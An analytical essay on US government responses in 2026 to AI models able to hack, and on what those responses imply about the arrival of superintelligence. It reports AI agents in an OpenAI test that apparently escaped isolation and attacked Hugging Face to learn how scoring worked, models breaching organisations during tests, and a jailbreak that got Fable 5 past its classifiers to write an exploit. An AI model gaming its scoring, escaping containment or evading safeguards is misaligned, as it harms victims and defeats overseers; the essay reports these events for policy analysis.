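In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained of a "doomer industrial complex". Trump had already revoked President Biden's order that companies test their models for safety and share the results with the government. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* collects these remarks and attributes the later change of mind to Mythos. (Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

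The first sign of the change came about a week before the launch, when Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety by telephone with the heads of leading technology companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. The meeting was easy to arrange because many of the bankers were already in Washington for another one, Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports.

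By 19 April the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was trying to cut the company off. The two had fallen out because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. An agency has little reason to use a product from a company that its own department is fighting in court unless it thinks the product is unusually good. The NSA's use of Mythos is therefore much better evidence than a speech would be that officials believed in the model's hacking ability.

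Other agencies knew less. CISA, which helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, had been briefed on Mythos, but Axios reported on 21 April that it still had no access to the model. More than 40 companies and other organisations did. Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies in early May and the House Homeland Security Committee later that month, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Officials were again learning about AI from a company that sold it, but this time the NSA could try the model itself and AISI had tested it independently, so officials were not just repeating the company's claims.

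In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before release, similar to the Biden policy it had scrapped. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to 120 companies. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly taken calls from Sacks and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He also feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

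He finally signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for 90 days of early access instead of 30, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Judged by the length of the review, official alarm fell by two-thirds, but the models had not become any less capable, and lobbying is a simpler explanation for the shorter period.

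In the same order, the White House told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) states, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

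In the statement, this remark follows a prediction that frontier models will transform how hackers attack computers and how others defend them. The agencies didn't mention general AI or superintelligence, though the remark sounds like a forecast of superintelligence out of context. They advised companies to install security updates faster, replace old systems that no longer receive updates, limit who can get into important systems and rehearse for a break-in, and they admitted that none of this advice was new.

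The warning also came late, 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that many experts in AI and cyber security had been saying much the same for a year. The agencies may have had secret evidence too, but an outsider couldn't have inferred that from a warning that repeated what experts had already said publicly. The statement was still useful to company directors who had ignored the experts but would listen to the NSA.

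### Who suspended Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, had stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests which look like hacking.

Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring every foreign national from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans.

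That evening, the action looked to outsiders like the best kind of evidence a government can give, because it was sudden and costly and no public event explained it. They could reasonably have guessed that officials had seen the model do something frightening.

The explanation was more ordinary. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Commerce Department issued the ban after Amazon warned the government. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the exploit, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

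Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so its account needs some caution. But a coalition of leading cyber security experts made the same argument, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought more highly of Fable's original safeguards than the directive suggests.

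The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from a research group worried about AI risks, is more sympathetic to the officials. Anthropic itself thought the version without safeguards was too dangerous to release, so an easy way around them would have been a real threat to national security. Officials who didn't yet know how serious Amazon's discovery was could sensibly have acted first and investigated afterwards. On this reading, the directive is evidence that the officials were cautious, but little evidence of how capable the model was.

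The quarrel between Anthropic and the administration may also have played a part. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Dislike of Anthropic therefore can't be the whole explanation.

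Rivalry with China poorly explains why a government would slow down its own companies, but the Fable directive was only partly a slowdown. It hurt an American company, but on paper it left American customers free to use the model. When the government began to relax the directive on 26 June, American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back first. A government would do the same with any valuable technology it wanted to keep from its rivals.

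### The break-ins of July and the inquiries

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reported in August that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

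Hugging Face disclosed the July attack within days, on 16 July. About eight weeks later, in September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press. That briefing is hard to attribute to the break-ins alone, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for slower AI development 11 days earlier.

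An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and protects consumers, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, so something other than the attack must have prompted it.

These are the delays between each event and the official response:

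| Public event | Official response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | Bessent and Powell warn the banks, 7 April | Same day |
| | The NSA is using the model, by 19 April | 12 days or less |
| | CAISI signs three more testing agreements, 5 May | 4 weeks |
| | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, 2 June | 8 weeks |
| | Five Eyes agencies issue their warning, 22 June | 11 weeks |
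| Anthropic releases Fable 5, 9 June | The government bars foreigners, 12 June | 3 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | Hawley opens an investigation, September | About 8 weeks |
| | AI executives brief the UN Security Council, 23 September | 10 weeks |

The delays before CAISI's agreements and the executive order only roughly measure how long officials took to react, since lawyers may have been working on the agreements before Mythos appeared. Even so, the public measures clearly lagged behind other evidence of how well AI could hack. During the eight weeks it took to produce the executive order, a forecaster could have learned about Mythos from Anthropic's announcement and AISI's test results.

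The only official response known to have come before Anthropic announced the model was the telephone call by Vance and Bessent. The call could have given an outsider about a week's warning, but the press reported it only after the announcement. Like the Manhattan Project, though on a far smaller scale, it was a leading indicator that outsiders could not use.

### What government testers see first

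CAISI is the main American body that examines models before release. It has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies could take part. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities.

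Britain's AISI also tests models before release. In the weeks before Fable's launch, AISI, the US government and private testers tried to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic describes an earlier collaboration in which it showed government testers the scores its classifiers gave their requests so they could adjust their attacks. At times the company and the testers were in touch daily. The testers could therefore learn things about a model's weaknesses that an ordinary user would have struggled to discover.

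The 30 days in the June order cover only officials' lead over other trusted partners, and their lead over the public may be longer. Trusted partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, and 63 days later, on 9 June, the public got a model that Anthropic described as similarly capable. On that schedule, officials could use a new model up to 93 days before the public. But Anthropic announced Mythos's abilities on the day the partners got it, so officials would have had secret knowledge of them for only the first 30 days.

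The public has learned rather little about unreleased American models from the testers' published work. CAISI has released evaluations of Chinese models, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro that NIST lists among its work for April 2026. That model is open-weight, so outsiders can download and test it too. AISI's results on Mythos Preview were more informative because few people could have checked Anthropic's claims.

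In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports while they put the president's order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, contains a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish again. Budd was mainly concerned about American competitiveness, but the pause also matters to forecasters. Official behaviour is one of the few clues to what the tests found when CAISI publishes nothing, whereas it adds no information about the findings if all the results are public.

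The government's response is still a poor clue to how close superintelligence is. Some of the administration's own officials thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI had also just lost a director, Collin Burns, who was forced out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A government in this state may overlook an alarming result or react strongly to a minor one, as it may have done with Fable. A forecaster would learn more if officials suddenly restricted a model that nobody outside its developer had heard of.

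### From hacking to superintelligence

The measures officials took from April to June were about hacking, which AI had already shown it could do. A model can be excellent at hacking without being close to superintelligence. Hacking is unusually easy for an AI model to practise, because a computer can quickly check whether an attack has worked. It is much harder to check whether a model has given a government good advice or picked a research project worth ten years of someone's life.

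Governments would have reacted to Mythos in much the same way even if superintelligence were fifty years away, because a tool that lets amateurs break into banks is a problem for the Treasury whatever happens to AI afterwards. For anyone who already knows about the model, the official reaction is therefore little further evidence of how close superintelligence is.

People who take the reaction more seriously can reply that hacking draws on a broader skill. A model finds flaws in software because it understands code, and AI researchers also spend much of their time writing code. Anthropic itself links hacking to coding. Technology Magazine's *Inside the Talks Between Anthropic CEO and the White House* quotes the company's claim that models have reached "a level of coding capability" at which they hack better than all but the most skilled humans.

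The second part appears in an essay Anthropic published on 4 June, which the Center for AI Safety summarises. Anthropic pointed to how quickly Claude was improving at coding and argued that people were doing less and less of the work at each stage of AI development. It described three possible futures. In the first, which it thought unlikely, progress levels off. In the second, AI keeps speeding up research under human supervision. In the third, AI takes over its own development completely and each generation builds a better one, which could end in superintelligence. On this view, a model that can take over a simulated company network shows an early form of the skill that could let AI improve itself.

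This is a good reply, and it makes Mythos much more relevant to superintelligence than AlphaGo was, because a program that writes excellent code can help people build better programs and one that plays Go can't. But the argument still has some large gaps. Finding a mistake in somebody else's software is different from inventing a new way to train a model. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and wait for the results, and a shortage of chips would slow an AI researcher just as it slows a human one. Even Anthropic thought AI might keep speeding up research without ever taking it over.

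But even if the reply is completely right, the evidence would be Mythos's coding ability, which the public knew about from April. Officials were reacting to a different consequence of the same ability. A forecaster who has read AISI's results can already work out what they imply for AI research, and won't learn more about that from an order to protect rural hospitals from hackers.

An official measure aimed at automated AI research would be much better evidence. Fear of hackers or rivalry with China would not easily explain a decision by Washington to stop American companies from using AI to build better AI in their own laboratories. The Center for AI Safety suggests that a government willing to block models that can hack might also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. Anthropic had already limited how much Fable 5 would help people build frontier models, but neither the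 June order nor the Five Eyes warning imposed a similar limit.

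## What US security agencies and practitioners say about superintelligence

American security agencies spent much of 2026 warning about AI that can hack, but they published almost nothing about superintelligence. The journalist Ken Klippenstein takes this as a reason not to worry. But in a think tank's survey of 111 people who work on national security, most expected AI with human-level ability in every field by 2032. This suggests that an agency's public documents can be a poor guide to what the people around it believe.

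### The threat assessment of March 2026

Each year the US intelligence agencies give Congress the Annual Threat Assessment, a public list of the main threats to the country. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 agencies, released the latest one on 18 March (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 20 days later, so the assessment predates the event that did most to change Washington's attitude to AI.

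*Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026) identifies three sentences in the assessment about the dangers of AI. The agencies called it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", wanted careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomous AI systems before anyone deployed them widely, and expected AI and quantum computing to have a significant effect on national security. Klippenstein found nothing in the assessment about superintelligence or human extinction.

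Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls AI a major subtheme of the assessment and points to passages on combat and economic competition. Klippenstein's count makes AI seem like a minor subject because it includes only the places where the agencies described AI itself as a danger, so both accounts can be right. Officials can write a lot about AI without expecting it to become superintelligent.

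Defense One also noted that the agencies had left out disinformation. They almost certainly knew about the threat, because the Department of Homeland Security had included AI-generated disinformation in its own list. The National Interest (2026) likewise criticizes the assessment for hedging on specific cyber operations that were already under way. The agencies had known cases to discuss. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that in September 2025 Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack companies and government agencies with little human help.

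The agencies may know a lot about a subject they leave out of the public assessment. They may want to keep what they know secret, they may disagree about it when the assessment has to represent all of them, or they may think other threats matter more. In the assessment, ODNI (2026) warns against assuming that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States or is equally important. Superintelligence is also an awkward subject for these agencies because they mostly study foreign threats, and the leading AI developers are American companies.

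### Klippenstein's argument

Klippenstein published his article on 14 September 2026, when newspapers were running many warnings about human extinction. He argues that nearly everyone in the debate stands to gain from the position they take. AI companies profit from the attention that frightening predictions bring. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known critics of those predictions, favour open-weight models, which licensing rules could hurt. Klippenstein trusts the intelligence agencies more. He admits that they sometimes exaggerate threats too, but he thinks they see AI as only magnifying existing dangers.

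The admission strengthens his argument. An agency can use a frightening threat to ask for a bigger budget, so if it has a chance to warn Congress about superintelligence and doesn't, its leaders probably don't consider superintelligence urgent.

But the evidence is weaker than he suggests. Two of the three sentences he quotes are about keeping humans in control of autonomous machines, a mild version of the fear he thinks the agencies reject. His sources were also getting old. The homeland security assessment he cites dates from September 2024, as does some of the research behind his case, including a 2024 RAND report on global catastrophes. The intelligence assessment was six months old when he wrote, and the British AI Security Institute estimates that models' hacking ability had more than doubled in that time.

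He also calls the three sentences the "sum total" of what the agencies say about the dangers of AI. But in June the NSA, one of the 18 agencies, had joined the Five Eyes warning about AI and hacking. That warning contradicts his count but not his main point, because it didn't mention superintelligence either.

A bigger problem with using Klippenstein's article as a forecast is that it discusses AI's dangers rather than when superintelligence will arrive. RAND's researchers looked at whether AI could cause human extinction through engineered pathogens, geoengineering or nuclear war, and Klippenstein stresses the physical and practical obstacles to all three. Those obstacles might make superintelligence less deadly, but they wouldn't delay its arrival, so someone could agree with his whole article and still expect superintelligence by 2030.

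### Who answered the practitioners' survey

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a survey that asked directly about dates. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST invited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July, 16 of them in an interview. Each respondent could claim $150.

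Of the 111 respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly a quarter had served for at least 20. They included retired generals and former under secretaries. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 21% in the intelligence agencies. Only about 20 respondents had worked in the intelligence agencies, so the survey is a poor guide to what intelligence officers believe.

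The sample probably also leans towards people who take AI seriously. About 85% of respondents worked on AI risks and opportunities as part of their jobs, and IST acknowledges that people with a special interest in the subject may be overrepresented. About 80% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2035, but the share among everyone invited could be as low as about 25%, if none of the 239 people who didn't complete the survey agreed. The true figure is surely somewhere in between.

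The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against risks from advanced AI, supported the survey and was IST's partner in the project, which they launched in October 2025. That month, FLI also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. FLI's involvement is a possible source of bias, although IST says that its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in forecasting surveys, helped with the questions. The answers don't read like campaign material either, since a majority of respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next 50 years below 1%.

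### Their dates for AGI and superintelligence

IST asked about "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems, which would significantly surpass humans in all domains. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) These are demanding definitions, since a model that was brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at running an office would fail both. The main results were:

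| Question | Typical answer | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032 | 63% said by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| When will ASI-like systems follow? | Median 2038 | 81% said within ten years of AGI; 20 people said never |
| Will there be reliable warning signs before AGI? | Evenly split | 39% were confident, 39% sceptical and 5% very confident |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33% | The middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
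| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | Most said below 10% | 26% said at least 10% |

The median gap between respondents' dates for AGI and superintelligence was five years, although the two median dates are six years apart. These figures can differ because the median of individual gaps need not equal the gap between medians. It matters more whether IST left out the 20 people who said "never" when it calculated the median. If it did, 2038 is earlier than the median for the whole group would be.

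Respondents also gave an early date, by which they thought superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving, and a late date, by which they thought it had a 90% chance. Seventeen of them put their dates in an impossible order, for example with the 90% date before the middle one, and another two had them exactly backwards. IST kept only the middle dates from the 17. Evidently, people can work in government for years without getting used to forecasting with probabilities, so the medians are more useful than any one person's range.

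The answers about control are harder to interpret. The median respondent saw a one in three chance that AI would operate outside human control by 2036, but most thought a catastrophe on the scale of 10 million deaths unlikely even by 2050, so many must have had something less drastic in mind than an AI takeover. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were outside human control in an ordinary sense, although the attack became public only the day after the survey closed. Somebody who counted such an incident as loss of control would now have to answer close to 100%, while somebody who imagined a permanent takeover might still say 5%. This could help explain why the answers clustered at the two extremes.

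The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) claimed more than its survey could support when it announced in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. Only 56 respondents gave definite answers about both the risk and their own limit. Of those, 45% put the risk above their limit and 16% put it in the same range, a total of 34 people, or fewer than a third of those who took part. The limits also varied widely. When IST asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for leadership in AI, 35% of respondents said less than 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to give a figure.

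### Whether practitioners have private information

Some respondents could have known classified facts about AI that might have influenced their answers, but their dates were close to those of public forecasters. IST thinks this shows that AI is advancing so clearly that different groups can all see it. Another explanation is that the groups read the same things. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, published a sceptical essay called *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. It finds that the fears in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters, are widespread among defence intellectuals, and it also discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's popular essay on AGI. People who had read both *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essay would probably give early dates whether or not they had a security clearance.

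The respondents gave little reason to think that the government had secret knowledge. Asked what the national security community understood least about AI, many complained that it lacked technical experts and relied on companies for information. One called it "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality." Several said it had no independent way to test AI systems. They may have underrated the government's testers, who examine some models before release. But if people with ten years in government don't think officials can check the companies' claims, their own forecasts probably rest on public evidence.

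Some rejected the question, arguing that AGI and superintelligence weren't useful ideas for making policy or that companies kept changing the definitions to attract investment.

The survey shows that at least some experienced people in Washington expect AGI in the early 2030s, although the agencies have published no such forecast. For someone who already follows the public forecasts, it adds little evidence about whether those people are right.

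### If superintelligence were near, would the state act?

The argument from inaction holds that a government which saw superintelligence coming would by now have nationalised the AI companies, declared an emergency or stopped the training of larger models. It depends on several assumptions:

- Somebody in government would notice that superintelligence was close.
- The people with authority would believe it.
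- They would want to take the kind of action the argument has in mind.
- The public would be able to see it.

Suppose each of these has a fairly generous probability of 0.8, given that the ones before it are true. The probability of all four is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, which is less than half of the 0.9 that made silence such strong evidence in the first invented example.

The survey supports the first assumption, since many practitioners have noticed how quickly AI is improving. It casts doubt on the second, because respondents widely agreed that their colleagues underestimated the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. If they are right, officials could fail to act because their superiors underestimate how quickly AI is improving, and an outsider could learn nothing about the technology from that inaction.

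The third assumption is no safer, because an official who expects superintelligence may want to build it faster. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the effort to make AI do what people intend. In June the White House told defence and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI. Somebody waiting for the government to restrain the companies would have counted both as inaction. The last assumption can fail completely, as it did when the government kept the Manhattan Project secret.

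Officials who agreed with the median respondent would expect superintelligence in 2038, 12 years after the survey, and might well think it too early to take over an industry. Inaction in 2026 is therefore at most weak evidence against that belief.

### The comparison with pandemics

Governments also neglect dangers that are much easier to understand than superintelligence. In their January 2019 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies warned that the country remained vulnerable to a flu pandemic or another large outbreak of disease. The government had used up much of its stock of protective masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not properly replaced them. When Covid-19 arrived, the national stockpile had about 1% of the masks officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Anyone who inferred in 2019 that no pandemic was coming because the government had not bought more masks would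 have been wrong within a year.

This is a good reply to the argument from inaction, because the agencies knew about the danger and had even written about it publicly. It shows that a government can know about a danger that is near and still do very little, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

The comparison is imperfect because a new virus can appear without notice, whereas superintelligence would probably follow a series of increasingly impressive models. Officials can react to those models, as they did to Mythos and Fable 5. But with Fable, they had a particular product, a company to write to and an export law ready to use. Nobody has prepared an equivalent for superintelligence. Respondents to IST's survey repeatedly said that no procedure existed for turning a warning sign into a decision.

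### Why agencies are slow

Some of the delay comes from how agencies write. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes an analyst who can use an AI system to find connections in seconds, but then waits hours or days for other agencies to comment, colleagues to check the sources and somebody to approve the result. A threat assessment that covers 18 agencies and appears once a year is slower still. Even if the agencies had changed their minds on 7 April 2026, their next assessment would not have been due until 2027.

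A shortage of technical staff makes it harder for security agencies to change their minds. An agency that can't tell a real advance from a sales pitch may ignore both. When IST asked what would help or hinder the armed forces in using AI, respondents mentioned the workforce more than anything else. They also complained about data that couldn't be shared between systems, and slow purchasing rules came up in roughly a quarter of the answers about obstacles. One respondent thought the military had almost no tolerance for failed programmes, which gives officials a good reason to wait until others have tried a new tool.

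Agencies are nonetheless using AI, mostly as office software. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*. CIA deputy director Michael Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to help analysts with basic tasks such as drafting and editing, and he promised that AI would not do the analysts' thinking for them. This plan is sensible for the models the CIA has now, but it reveals almost nothing about what the CIA expects from later ones.

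Politicians also suffer from present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to costs and benefits that come today rather than later. In a simple version of the economists' model, a minister counts anything in the future at half its value. Suppose a safety programme costs 10 units now and will prevent 16 units of harm in a few years. The minister counts the benefit as 8, which is less than 10, and rejects the programme. But if an adviser proposes starting next year, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so the minister counts them as 5 and 8 and agrees. A year later the cost is immediate again, and the minister postpones the programme again. A government like this will produce many plans and strategies for a distant danger but do very little else about it.

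Present bias matters less once harm has begun. In early December 2026, Hot Air's *China Hacked the CIA and FBI* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that hackers tied to China had probably used an AI tool called Artex to get into systems used by the CIA and FBI. A Chinese engineer had released Artex months earlier, in the summer, supposedly for cyber defence. The American cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert about AI-enabled hacking that week, and Canada's government warned that it might take some public websites offline to protect them.

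These causes of delay can explain why a government does little about something it expects in ten years. They explain less well why it would do nothing about something its leaders expect next year, since those leaders would face the consequences of waiting and secrets would be hard to keep. The absence of emergency measures is therefore some evidence that America's leaders don't expect superintelligence within months, but it is hardly any evidence about the 2030s.

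### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress ordered the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee, led jointly by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must study how AI might develop into AGI, assess what America's rivals are doing, and write a policy for adopting and overseeing systems more advanced than any that exist today.

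The idea for the committee came from Congress, which passed the law almost four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the committee is not a sign that the Pentagon has seen AGI coming. Congress could reasonably want such a committee even if it thought AGI had only a small chance of arriving in the next decade, because a committee of senior officials who already have other jobs costs very little compared with the AGI project that the US-China commission had wanted.

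The committee's deadlines are also a poor guide to how close superintelligence is. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of that year, about four years before the median practitioner expects AGI. Congress often sets end dates for such bodies, so this one doesn't mean that Congress expects the question to be settled by then.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention the committee only in passing, as part of the administration's push to adopt AI faster. The committee's report could be more useful to forecasters than the annual threat assessment, because its members can ask for classified test results and the law requires them to consider AGI specifically. But Congress didn't require the report before 2027, so its absence in 2026 is no evidence about how close AGI is.

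## The US order to call AI "Super Intelligence"

Klippenstein found no mention of superintelligence in the threat assessment that American intelligence agencies published in March 2026. Six months later, President Trump ordered the whole executive branch, including those agencies, to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Officials' use of the new term after that order does not show that they changed their minds about AI.

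### What agencies must write

On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law allows, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. Trump was already using the name before the order. A week earlier, Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described Trump's attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art, and on 25 September the White House used the same name for its talks with China.

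For now, Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, which Congress enacted in January 2021, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The definition covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. It arguably includes a program that recommends films, which a federal report could therefore correctly call "Super Intelligence".

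In the full text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, Trump also wrote that today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and increasingly represent a new era. He cited no test results, named no model and gave no date. He credited the systems with amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity in science, medicine and other fields. That describes machines that help scientists, whereas superintelligence usually means machines that would far outdo the best of them.

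He also wrote that these technologies far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. That is doubtful. John McCarthy and three colleagues used the term in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, where they hoped to find out how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Current models use language very well, but they can't yet improve themselves without people.

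### Why Trump wanted a new name

The official reason for the change is that "Super Intelligence" better conveys the technology's promise and its "limitless opportunities". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes Trump telling reporters that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news", which suggests that he simply disliked the word "artificial".

AI was also unpopular. Many Americans blamed it for rising electricity prices and lost jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Hindustan Times, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in November's midterm elections said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

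A president who wants to improve AI's image has the same reason to rename it whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty, so the likelihood ratio of the new name is very close to 1. The choice might suggest that Trump wasn't worried, since campaigners associate superintelligence with human extinction, and an official who shared their fears probably wouldn't use the word to make AI more popular. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the name more aspirational than accurate.

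### The definition due in November

Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence". The adviser had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the definition of AI, and which other laws would need to change. The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal seems to have become public by 4 December. The adviser may still have met the deadline. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, points out that the order leaves open whether the White House will publish the proposal.

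Trump asked for a definition that reflects the capabilities he had just attributed to frontier systems. An adviser who followed this instruction would probably write one that current models already meet. The government could then announce that "Super Intelligence" had arrived without any model having improved. A definition could be useful evidence if officials were free to choose the threshold, because putting it above every existing model would show that they thought superintelligence was still to come.

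Only Congress can change the legal definition, and Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Some members of Congress use "superintelligence" in its older sense. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as a limit on one type of AI. In the executive branch's new terminology, the ban would sound like a ban on all AI.

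### The accord with six companies

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The companies committed themselves to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor dangerous abilities and keep models from breaking into computer systems
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
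- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board of directors to oversee the rest

The accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding". Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to aim for their board committees to meet by the January date.

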